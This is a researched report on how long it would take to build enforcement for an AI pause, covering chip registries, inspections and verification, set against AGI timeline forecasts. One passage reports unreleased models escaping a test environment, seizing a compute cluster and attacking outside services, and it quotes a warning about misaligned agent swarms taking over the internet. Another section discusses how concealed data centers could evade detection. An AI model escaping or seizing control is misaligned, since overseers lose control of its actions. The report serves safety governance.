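# How long it would take to build enforcement for an AI pause, and whether short AGI timelines leave enough time

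## What a pause has to enforce, and what "ready" means

An AI pause is an enforced stop or limit on the development of more capable AI, in one country or in many. Some proposals would forbid only the largest new training runs. Others would also restrict research or switch off whole data centers. All of them need someone who can find the relevant computers, see what they are doing, and act when a company or government breaks the rules. Much of what this requires does not exist yet. Nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies asked for it in the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026, which Leicht and Singer discuss in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026).

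Halt infrastructure is the set of records, devices, inspectors, laws and agreements that let a government enforce a pause. How long it takes to build matters because a pause has a deadline. That deadline could be the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, or of AI that automates AI research. Some forecasters expect one or the other within about five years, and such forecasts are called short timelines.

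### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI. Nearly all of it comes from specialized chips, installed by the thousand in data centers. Because the chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, divides the number of simple (8-bit) operations a chip can perform by the number an H100 can perform. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of them were running. The unit is crude because it measures only arithmetic and leaves out memory and the links between chips, which also determine how well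 a chip runs AI agents.

Training creates or improves a model. It has a long first stage, pre-training, and a later one, post-training, in which developers sharpen particular skills and behavior. Inference runs the finished model, whether for a paying customer or for the developer's own researchers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference for its users and research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Most chips that run AI can also train it, as MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods points out, so an operator who claims to be doing only inference has to offer some proof. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for a halt.)

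Rules on training usually cap the total number of operations in a run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that sets the cap at 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Enforcing such a cap means focusing on large groups of chips, because small groups take years to reach it. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, ten thousand of them reach the cap in about three days, while sixteen, the most the draft would allow outside monitored sites, need about five years.

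A cap on training does not restrict models that already exist. If one of those models can do AI research, the dangerous activity is inference, which a developer can do without starting a large training run. A government that can only restrict training may be unable to stop this. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore treats restricting training, post-training and inference as separate capacities.

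### Why enforcement starts with chips

Chips are harder to copy and easier to see than data or algorithms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons for focusing on compute: advanced AI requires it, large amounts of it are detectable, governments can withhold it, inspectors can measure it, and few companies control it.

That last reason matters a great deal. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest circuits (Koopmanschap and Barten 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). The best place to count new chips may be late in the production line. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply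 of both high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processor, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. Inspectors would therefore have far fewer unrelated chips to sort through at a packaging plant than at a wafer plant.

Ownership is concentrated too. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Of the compute added since 2022, 72% is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so an agreement between the two countries would cover more than four fifths of that compute.

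Large data centers are hard to hide. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that satellites can identify it by its cooling plant. A hundred H100-equivalents, however, fit in an ordinary-looking 12-meter container.

Controlling chips also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, about 1,100 chips could do what takes 10,000 today. This is why their draft restricts research on algorithms as well as the use of chips.

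### The five parts of enforcement

Enforcing a pause first requires knowing where the AI chips are. That takes a compute registry (an official record of who holds them, how many, and where) and a way to track new chips from the factory to the data center. Enforcement then requires control over the chips. This control can be crude, such as a ban on moving chips or a switch that cuts their power, or it can be an on-chip mechanism, a function in the chip or its firmware that reports the chip's location or limits its use.

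The third part is inspectors, who can count hardware in data centers, install cameras, read company records and question staff. The fourth is workload verification, which means checking what a data center computes, for example that it runs only approved models. The fifth is an agreement with penalties, which has to specify what is forbidden, who decides that a violation has occurred and what happens then. Technical work tends not to cover that last point. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, end their analysis at the detection of a violation. Scher and colleagues go further, describing responses that escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to active disruption of a violator's AI project.

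These parts are at very different stages. Barnett and colleagues grade each measure's technical readiness as "high" if no technological hurdle remains, "medium" if real-world use needs significant effort, and "low" if not even a working prototype exists. Tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centers both get "high". Gathering chips into declared data centers gets "medium", and tracking a chip's location through its own hardware gets "low". These grades are the researchers' preliminary estimates, and they don't cover law or staffing. A government can have technology graded "high" and still spend a year writing the statute, hiring inspectors and getting them access to data centers.

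One part of enforcement can also substitute for another. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors could start counting chips in data centers at once, whereas the great majority of the methods in their survey need years of research and development first. Both researchers work at MIRI, which wants a halt, so this is an admission against their interest and deserves some weight. No single figure can show how long enforcement takes to build, because that depends on how much a government wants to keep running during the pause.

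### Three grades of pause

An emergency shutdown leaves almost nothing running. Operators switch data centers off, and inspectors or instruments confirm that they stay off. The draft by Scher and colleagues reserves this for hardware whose use nobody can verify. The owner powers it down, and monitors check continuously that it is not operating. This is technically the easiest grade, because nobody has to tell one computation from another, and an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. It works only on sites that the authorities know about, and Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether it is feasible to shut down an AI system that has already spread to personal computers. A shutdown would also stop permitted uses along with forbidden ones, cutting off around a billion users of OpenAI alone.

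In an inspected slowdown, companies keep working with inspectors on site. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, argues for this approach and proposes whole-lab inspection. Inspectors from the United States and China would get broad physical access to AI companies in both countries and could read, but not alter, their messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could also audit the jobs that use the most compute, limit how long AI agents work unsupervised and check which skills post-training aims to improve. None of this needs new technology, since the companies already keep most of the records.

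It does need a definition of what is forbidden. Leicht and Singer observe that the industry has yet to agree whether a slower pace means a limit on what models can do, on how developers allocate compute, or on the balance between serving current models and building new ones. Inspecting only OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI would also miss most AI compute. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five companies add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, well under half of the 16 million then in operation. The chip registry would have to cover the rest.

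Verified operation replaces most of that human access with technical checks. Data centers keep running but do no forbidden work, and rivals can confirm this without reading each other's secrets. One method is to account for chip-hours. A data center records what every chip did, and inspectors test the record by re-running samples of the work on computers both sides trust. The operator then shows that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

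The standard is demanding. The same 10,000 H100s perform about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, ten times the ceiling in the draft treaty, so inspectors must account for at least 90% of the chip-hours. Over a full year they must account for more than 99%, because a violator can spread one run across many months. Estimates of how soon such checks could work vary widely. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verifying rules on AI work in data centers looks possible within a few years, given serious effort and purpose-built devices. Expert opinion in the UN board's brief on verification hardware ranges from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

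The five parts have a different job in each grade:

| | Emergency shutdown | Inspected slowdown | Verified operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Find every large site | Find every large site, including those outside the inspected companies | Follow individual chips over time |
| Controlling chips | Cut the power | Rely mainly on company controls | Fit devices that report or limit use |
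| Inspectors | Confirm that hardware stays off | Work inside companies | Install devices and look for tampering |
| Checking computation | Confirm that there is none | Read logs and question staff | Account for nearly all chip-hours |
| Agreement | Power to order a shutdown and watch it | Entry rights and a definition of forbidden work | Shared devices, thresholds and test procedures |

People who call a pause feasible now and people who call it years away can both be right, because they are often talking about different columns of this table. The AI Frontiers commentary refers to inspectors, while the skeptics it answers want privacy-preserving technology that can withstand a hostile state.

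The grades can also follow one another. In a plan that Barnett and colleagues call "Last-minute Wake-up", governments first respond to an acute emergency and then set up worldwide monitoring. Depending on how far the technology has come, the monitoring either keeps chips off or permits some verified work. The pause could then start even if progress on verification were slow, but useful computing would stay off for longer.

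### The lead-time test

A part of the system is ready when it works at the scale the pause requires, with people in place to run it. A prototype in a laboratory does not count. Lead time is the time from the decision to build a part until that part is ready in this sense. Whether it arrives soon enough is a matter of addition:

delay before starting + lead time + safety margin ≤ time left before the milestone

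The milestone is whichever development the pause has to precede, such as AGI or automated AI research. The delay runs from today until someone with the authority and money to build enforcement decides to do so. The safety margin covers late deliveries, failed tests and the chance that the milestone comes earlier than forecast.

Suppose a government will take 6 months to decide on a system that takes 18 months to build, and wants a margin of 6 months. The total is 30 months. If the milestone is 24 months away, the system fails the test by 6 months. Deciding today or dropping the margin would cut the total to 24 months, but without a margin, a single late delivery would make the system arrive after the milestone. If the 6-month delay and the 6-month margin are both fixed, the longest lead time that passes is 12 months. An inspected slowdown might be ready in that time, but verified operation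 would not.

The lead time for a system with several parts is the length of its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. If training inspectors takes 9 months, building verification devices takes 18, and both can start on the same day, the system takes 18 months. If nobody will pay for the devices until negotiators have spent a year agreeing on their design, it takes 30 months.

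## Setting the deadline: which forecast and which milestone

The lead-time test compares the time needed to build enforcement with the time left before a milestone. To estimate the time left, a government has to choose the milestone and then decide how to handle forecasts that differ by years.

### Choosing the milestone

A pause has to work before the development it is meant to prevent, so if several developments are dangerous, the earliest sets the deadline. That is unlikely to be AGI, the usual focus of public debate. AI that automates AI research would probably come first, because AI research is only one kind of intellectual work and AI companies are deliberately trying to automate it.

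The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), divides AI progress into stages. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a later stage, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The stage after that is an AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task, which is a stricter standard than AGI.

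The first model too dangerous to train might not fit anywhere on this ladder. In July 2026, several unreleased OpenAI models together broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, extrapolated from this incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues for slowing capability gains. He wrote that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents that was just as misaligned but more capable might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet. He wrote this in September, so his window runs from March to September 2027, though he gave no probability. A government that shares his worry has between three and nine months left.

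It is also hard to recognize beforehand when an AI system would be "too dangerous to train." In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI in an accelerating loop. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, warns that extreme versions may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. A government therefore needs a substitute milestone it can measure. Automated AI research is the obvious candidate, because companies already track it and most dated forecasts concern it.

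Whatever the milestone, the deadline falls somewhat before it, because enforcement has to be in place when a forbidden training run starts. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs last three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the online forum LessWrong. A model forecast for December 2027 could therefore be in training by August. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, so a government that watches only public models will learn late that the milestone has been reached.

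### The time-horizon trend

The evidence that forecasters cite most comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the figure was about one hour.

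If the trend continues, the horizon after *t* months is:

27 hours × 2^(*t* / 3.6)

That gives about 270 hours after one year and about 2,700 after two, or roughly seven weeks and sixteen months of full-time work.

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays where it is, and estimates of the doubling time depend on which years go into them. In January 2026 METR (2026) calculated 196.5 days from all its data but 130.8 days from the data since 2023. Starting from 27 hours in each case:

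| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | Time until 2,000 hours (about a working year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | 270 hours | 2,700 hours | 22 months |
| 4.3 months (January 2026, data since 2023) | 190 hours | 1,300 hours | 27 months |
| 6.5 months (January 2026, all data) | 100 hours | 350 hours | 40 months |

An error in the starting point matters less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error that large would shift the forecast by only a little over four months.

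Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. The tenfold increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models' horizons are now longer than 30 minutes, so the finding casts more doubt on the long-run trend than on the recent one.

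A larger difficulty is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to which milestone. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues doubted that any finite horizon marks the arrival of an Automated Coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had earlier set the requirement at completing three-year tasks 80% of the time. He cut that to one-year tasks because a new model had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). At a 3.6-month doubling, that change brings the date forward by almost six months.

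We can also infer little from the trend about work whose results are hard to check. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answer and developers can train on the result. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. To automate research, an AI must be good at choosing what to study next, which is closer to these tasks than to fixing a bug.

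### Evidence from inside the companies

Company data bear more directly on automated research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude graded the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. None of the work was fully autonomous. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

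The rise in the share of work led by AI, from under 1% to 26% in six months, is striking even if the grading is generous, as it may well be when a model grades how its own maker uses it. But the share doesn't translate directly into speed, because a company whose AI leads a quarter of the work can still spend most of its time waiting for people to finish the rest.

After getting extensive access to Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised its researchers. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had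 several plausible readings. One published figure is a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress since October 2025, but METR had no decisive evidence of the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a different cause. Anthropic's jump in late 2025 may be the same one-off gain that OpenAI got earlier from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced them in 2024, and AI agents were not yet good enough to explain that jump.

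If that is right, there may be no feedback loop yet, and Anthropic's pace need not keep rising, though it need not fall back to the old pace either. One projection by Lifland and colleagues assumes no further acceleration from automation and still puts the Superhuman AI Researcher before the end of 2027.

A second kind of company data is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it further in particular skills. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss for 13 models, tested on the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity, the form in which OpenAI reported the loss, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

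This too might be a one-off. gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so the sudden drop could be two years of ordinary human research arriving at once. If so, extending the steeper line into 2027 would be a mistake. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could help find a burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027.

Neither view yields a date for a milestone, because models with similar loss can differ in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a training stage after pretraining that rewards good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage.

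### Forecasts that give a date

The AI Futures Project published its latest forecast on 10 November 2026. All its forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Lifland and colleagues used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
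|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate for Anthropic | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extension of AI's recent gains in "research taste" | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in how much AI speeds up software work per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extension of self-reported speedups from AI | Mid-2028 |

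The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first and fourth rows both depend on data from one company and METR's redacted assessment influenced the forecasters more than any other source. In the typical run behind the earliest date, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that none of the AI-designed evaluations were useful, although METR tested public models and Anthropic's internal ones may be better.

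The group has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Progress then outpaced their forecasts. In August 2026, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer from METR's work. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, but three months later he and his colleagues expected one in 2027. A government that had based its deadline on his August forecast would have had to make it at least a year earlier.

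Other forecasts are later. According to IFP, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, while a simple METR model projects that AI will handle over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. IFP adds that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speedup as of August 2026, and that full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress.

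The writer Ramez Naam makes the most detailed case against the early dates by comparing forecasts with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that at 80% reliability, the horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favoring tidy tasks with a clear right answer, while real work is messy.

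The time this adds depends on whether the gap is stable. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which at 3.6 months each would delay any given horizon by 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening. If so, real-world horizons are growing more slowly and the delay could be much longer. But his comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable records and may be ahead of the other two.

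Naam's evidence is strongest against early dates for AGI, since an employer can't replace a person with a system that fails unpredictably on ordinary work. It is weaker against Amodei's milestone, because a swarm of agents attacking computer networks can fail most of the time and try again.

### Planning with a distribution

Planners most need to know the chance that the milestone will arrive before the enforcement system works, and averaging these forecasts into one date would hide it. If the system takes two years to build and AGI has a 40% chance of arriving within two years, there is a 40% chance that the system will be too late.

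Using the median forecast as the deadline can make an enforcement plan look safe. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within three. Enforcement that takes two years to build would be ready a year before the median arrival date, but there would still be a 40% chance that AGI arrives first. If the build is equally likely to take two or three years, the chance of being late rises to 45%.

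The most likely year is no better as a deadline. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Many readers had read the scenario as predicting AGI in 2027.

A planner should base the deadline on how much risk of being late the government will accept. If it will accept a 10% risk, the deadline is the date by which there is a 10% chance that the milestone has been reached, which can be years before the median forecast.

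This also means a planner doesn't have to settle the argument between the AI Futures Project and its critics. Suppose a planner gives one-quarter weight to the middle of the project's range, a 50% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028, and three-quarters weight to a skeptical estimate of 2%. The combined chance is 14%. Even a planner who thinks the project's forecasters are probably wrong would therefore need a system ready by the end of 2027 to meet a 10% standard.

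A forecast range can also prove accurate after the forecaster has lost confidence in it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but the January range would still have been a good basis for planning.

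Enforcement that comes too late for one milestone can still be useful for the next, so each milestone needs its own test. An 18-month build that starts in December 2026 ends in June 2028. That is too late to prevent a Superhuman AI Researcher under the AI Futures Project's forecast, but it could still leave several years before AI does nearly all AI research under METR's simple model.

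## Finding and registering the chips that already exist

Inspectors need a list of data centers to visit, so a compute registry comes near the start of the critical path for any pause that goes further than shutting down a few well-known sites. Building one is mostly bookkeeping. A government collects production and sales records from chipmakers, matches them to the data centers that operators declare, compares the result with satellite images and electricity use, and then sends people to count the hardware.

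### From sales records to a count on site

Outsiders can already estimate how many chips exist without any legal powers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered from company earnings, prices and press reports. Most of its 90% confidence intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. If the world total of 20 million H100-equivalents were equally uncertain, the real number could be anywhere from 13 million to 30 million. The chip designers know what they shipped, so a government that can demand their records could replace the estimate with a count in weeks. It would also want figures from the packaging plants to check the designers' records. TSMC does most of that packaging, so Washington would need Taiwan's help.

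Finding out who owns the existing chips takes longer. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, chipmakers often record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, which is not the company that will run the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to specific companies. Epoch AI attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be, because the big cloud companies run data centers in many countries.

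Operators would therefore have to declare where their chips are and report any later sale or move. Part of this might not require a new law. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, use its existing powers to require notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled AI chip. Requiring reports on chips that never leave the United States would need a different legal basis.

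Some declarations will be wrong, and experience with US export controls suggests how large the errors could be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia cataloged the company's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000, and it is unclear where the rest were. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows whether investigators have noticed 10% of the diverted chips or 80%. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found further cases in just six months of government records and calls for checks on buyers both before and after the sale.

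Satellite images and electricity records can reveal sites that nobody declared. Epoch AI, a research institute, looks for data centers in news reports and satellite images, then uses permits and company disclosures to estimate their computing power. By September 2026 it had located an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites, up from 15% in an earlier version of its database, according to its *AI data centers*. Epoch AI uses public sources, so a government with better satellites and more analysts could probably locate well over 44%. The government would not need the consent of the country it was monitoring. IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring compute.

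Obtaining electricity records requires consent or a legal order. In early 2024 the US Energy Information Administration used an emergency procedure to make cryptocurrency miners report their power use. An industry group and a mining company sued, a federal court in Texas blocked the survey within weeks, and the agency agreed to destroy the answers it had received. A chip registry that relied on the same emergency procedure could lose months to a similar lawsuit.

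The last step is a count on site, which goes quickly if inspectors check a random sample. If 1% of an operator's declared racks are missing, a random check of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing rack. If two inspectors can check 30 racks a day, a site takes them ten days, and 20 pairs could cover Epoch AI's 86 sites in about two months. The method is weaker at the very largest sites. Anthropic and Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, so a missing 1% there would be the equivalent of 7,000 H100s.

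Rough estimates for the four steps are:

| Step | Legal power | Staff | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect production and sales records | Power to demand business records, plus help from Taiwan and South Korea | Dozens of analysts | 1 to 3 months |
| Match chips to declared sites | A duty to declare sites and transfers | Dozens of analysts and some lawyers | 3 to 6 months |
| Compare with satellite images and electricity use | None for satellites; access to utility records | Dozens of analysts | Alongside the first two |
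| Count at the largest sites | A right of entry | About 40 inspectors | About 2 months |

The records and the declarations can come in at the same time, but inspectors need a declaration before they can test it. The critical path for the large sites is therefore five to eight months if the legal powers exist on the first day, which they usually don't.

### How long the US reporting rule took

The United States has tried to build part of such a registry. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone with a computing cluster above a certain size had to report its location and computing power.

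The 90 days ended on 28 January 2024. A day later the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Act to make developers report. BIS then ran a pilot survey and drafted a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports. The draft appeared in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order, and the public had until 11 October to comment. BIS had still not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

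The first demand for information took three months, and a permanent system was still not in place after almost 15 months. Drafting, review and public comment caused the delay, not the number of companies, since BIS expected the rule to affect 15 at most. An emergency demand can skip much of that process, but it is easier to challenge in court, and any president can end a registry that rests on an executive order.

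The rule would also have missed many of the sites that matter for a pause. Its threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second at its peak, so a company could have owned almost 50,000 of them in one place without reporting them. Two of the pause proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would start regulating at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸, or about 50 and 500 H100s, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts at 16 H100s, as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* notes. Lowering the threshold that far would extend the rule from 15 companies to thousands of organizations, including universities, and the experience of 2024 is of little help in estimating how long that would take.

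### Reporting duties in late 2026

The federal government does not appear to have replaced the Biden order with a new requirement to report where AI chips are located. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but not to list their hardware. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

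The European Union's AI Act has required developers since August 2025 to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* notes that this is a tenth of the American threshold, but both rules cover models rather than chips. The EU's revised Energy Efficiency Directive comes much closer to a compute registry. It requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough for roughly 500 H100s, to report their size, power and energy use every year, with an exception for defense and civil protection.

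The directive provides a second measured lead time of 11 months. It took effect in October 2023, and the first reports were due in September 2024, four months later than originally planned because the Commission needed longer to write the detailed rules. Operators don't have to report how many AI chips they have, but adding that question to the existing form should take less time than creating a new registry. Europe is therefore better prepared than the United States in this respect, although far more of the chips are in the United States.

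China requires companies to register certain public AI services and reviews the energy use of large construction projects before approving them. Officials therefore hold files on many data centers, but Beijing does not publish a registry of chips. It could probably assemble one quickly because it controls the grid and the telecom companies. Convincing Washington that the registry was accurate would be harder. The United States would want to compare it with its own sales records and satellite images, and those records are least reliable for smuggled chips and chips that China makes itself.

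### The size at which detection breaks down

A registry will omit any chips that the search misses, and small sites are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten tried to establish how small a site would have to be to escape enforcement. They divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems: stopping forbidden work in monitored data centers, getting every new chip into a monitored data center, and finding the existing chips that are somewhere else. They sorted the measures in eight published proposals by the problem each one addresses, then asked whether the measures would still work as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrank.

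They expect the first two problems to remain solvable. If monitoring fails at a known site, the authorities can cut its power, and if new chips go missing, governments can halt production at the few plants that make them. Neither measure works against data centers that nobody knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten compared methods of detecting such sites at four sizes, from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 100. They put the enforcement breakdown point, below which a project can no longer be reliably detected, at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner makes no effort to hide it. If owners actively conceal their sites, they cannot rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000.

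The estimate depends on how data centers look from above and how many other buildings resemble them. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents occupies only about 2,000 square meters, but its cooling equipment makes it stand out, since just 3% of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. Power use also narrows the search. Between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for analysts to check one by one. But 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses have similar electricity bills.

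The figure of 10,000 is shaky because it rests largely on one program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. In its test, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the size below which detection fails could be as low as 4,000 H100-equivalents. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect even smaller sites. Concealment raises the threshold, but the evidence on its effect is even thinner.

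*Is a pause enforceable?*, Koopmanschap and Barten's forum post about the paper, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This conclusion covers only technical feasibility, because the paper leaves out legal and commercial obstacles. It also depends on which training runs count as dangerous. A thousand H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. Satellites would probably miss a site that small, so a limit that strict has to be enforced mainly through the registry.

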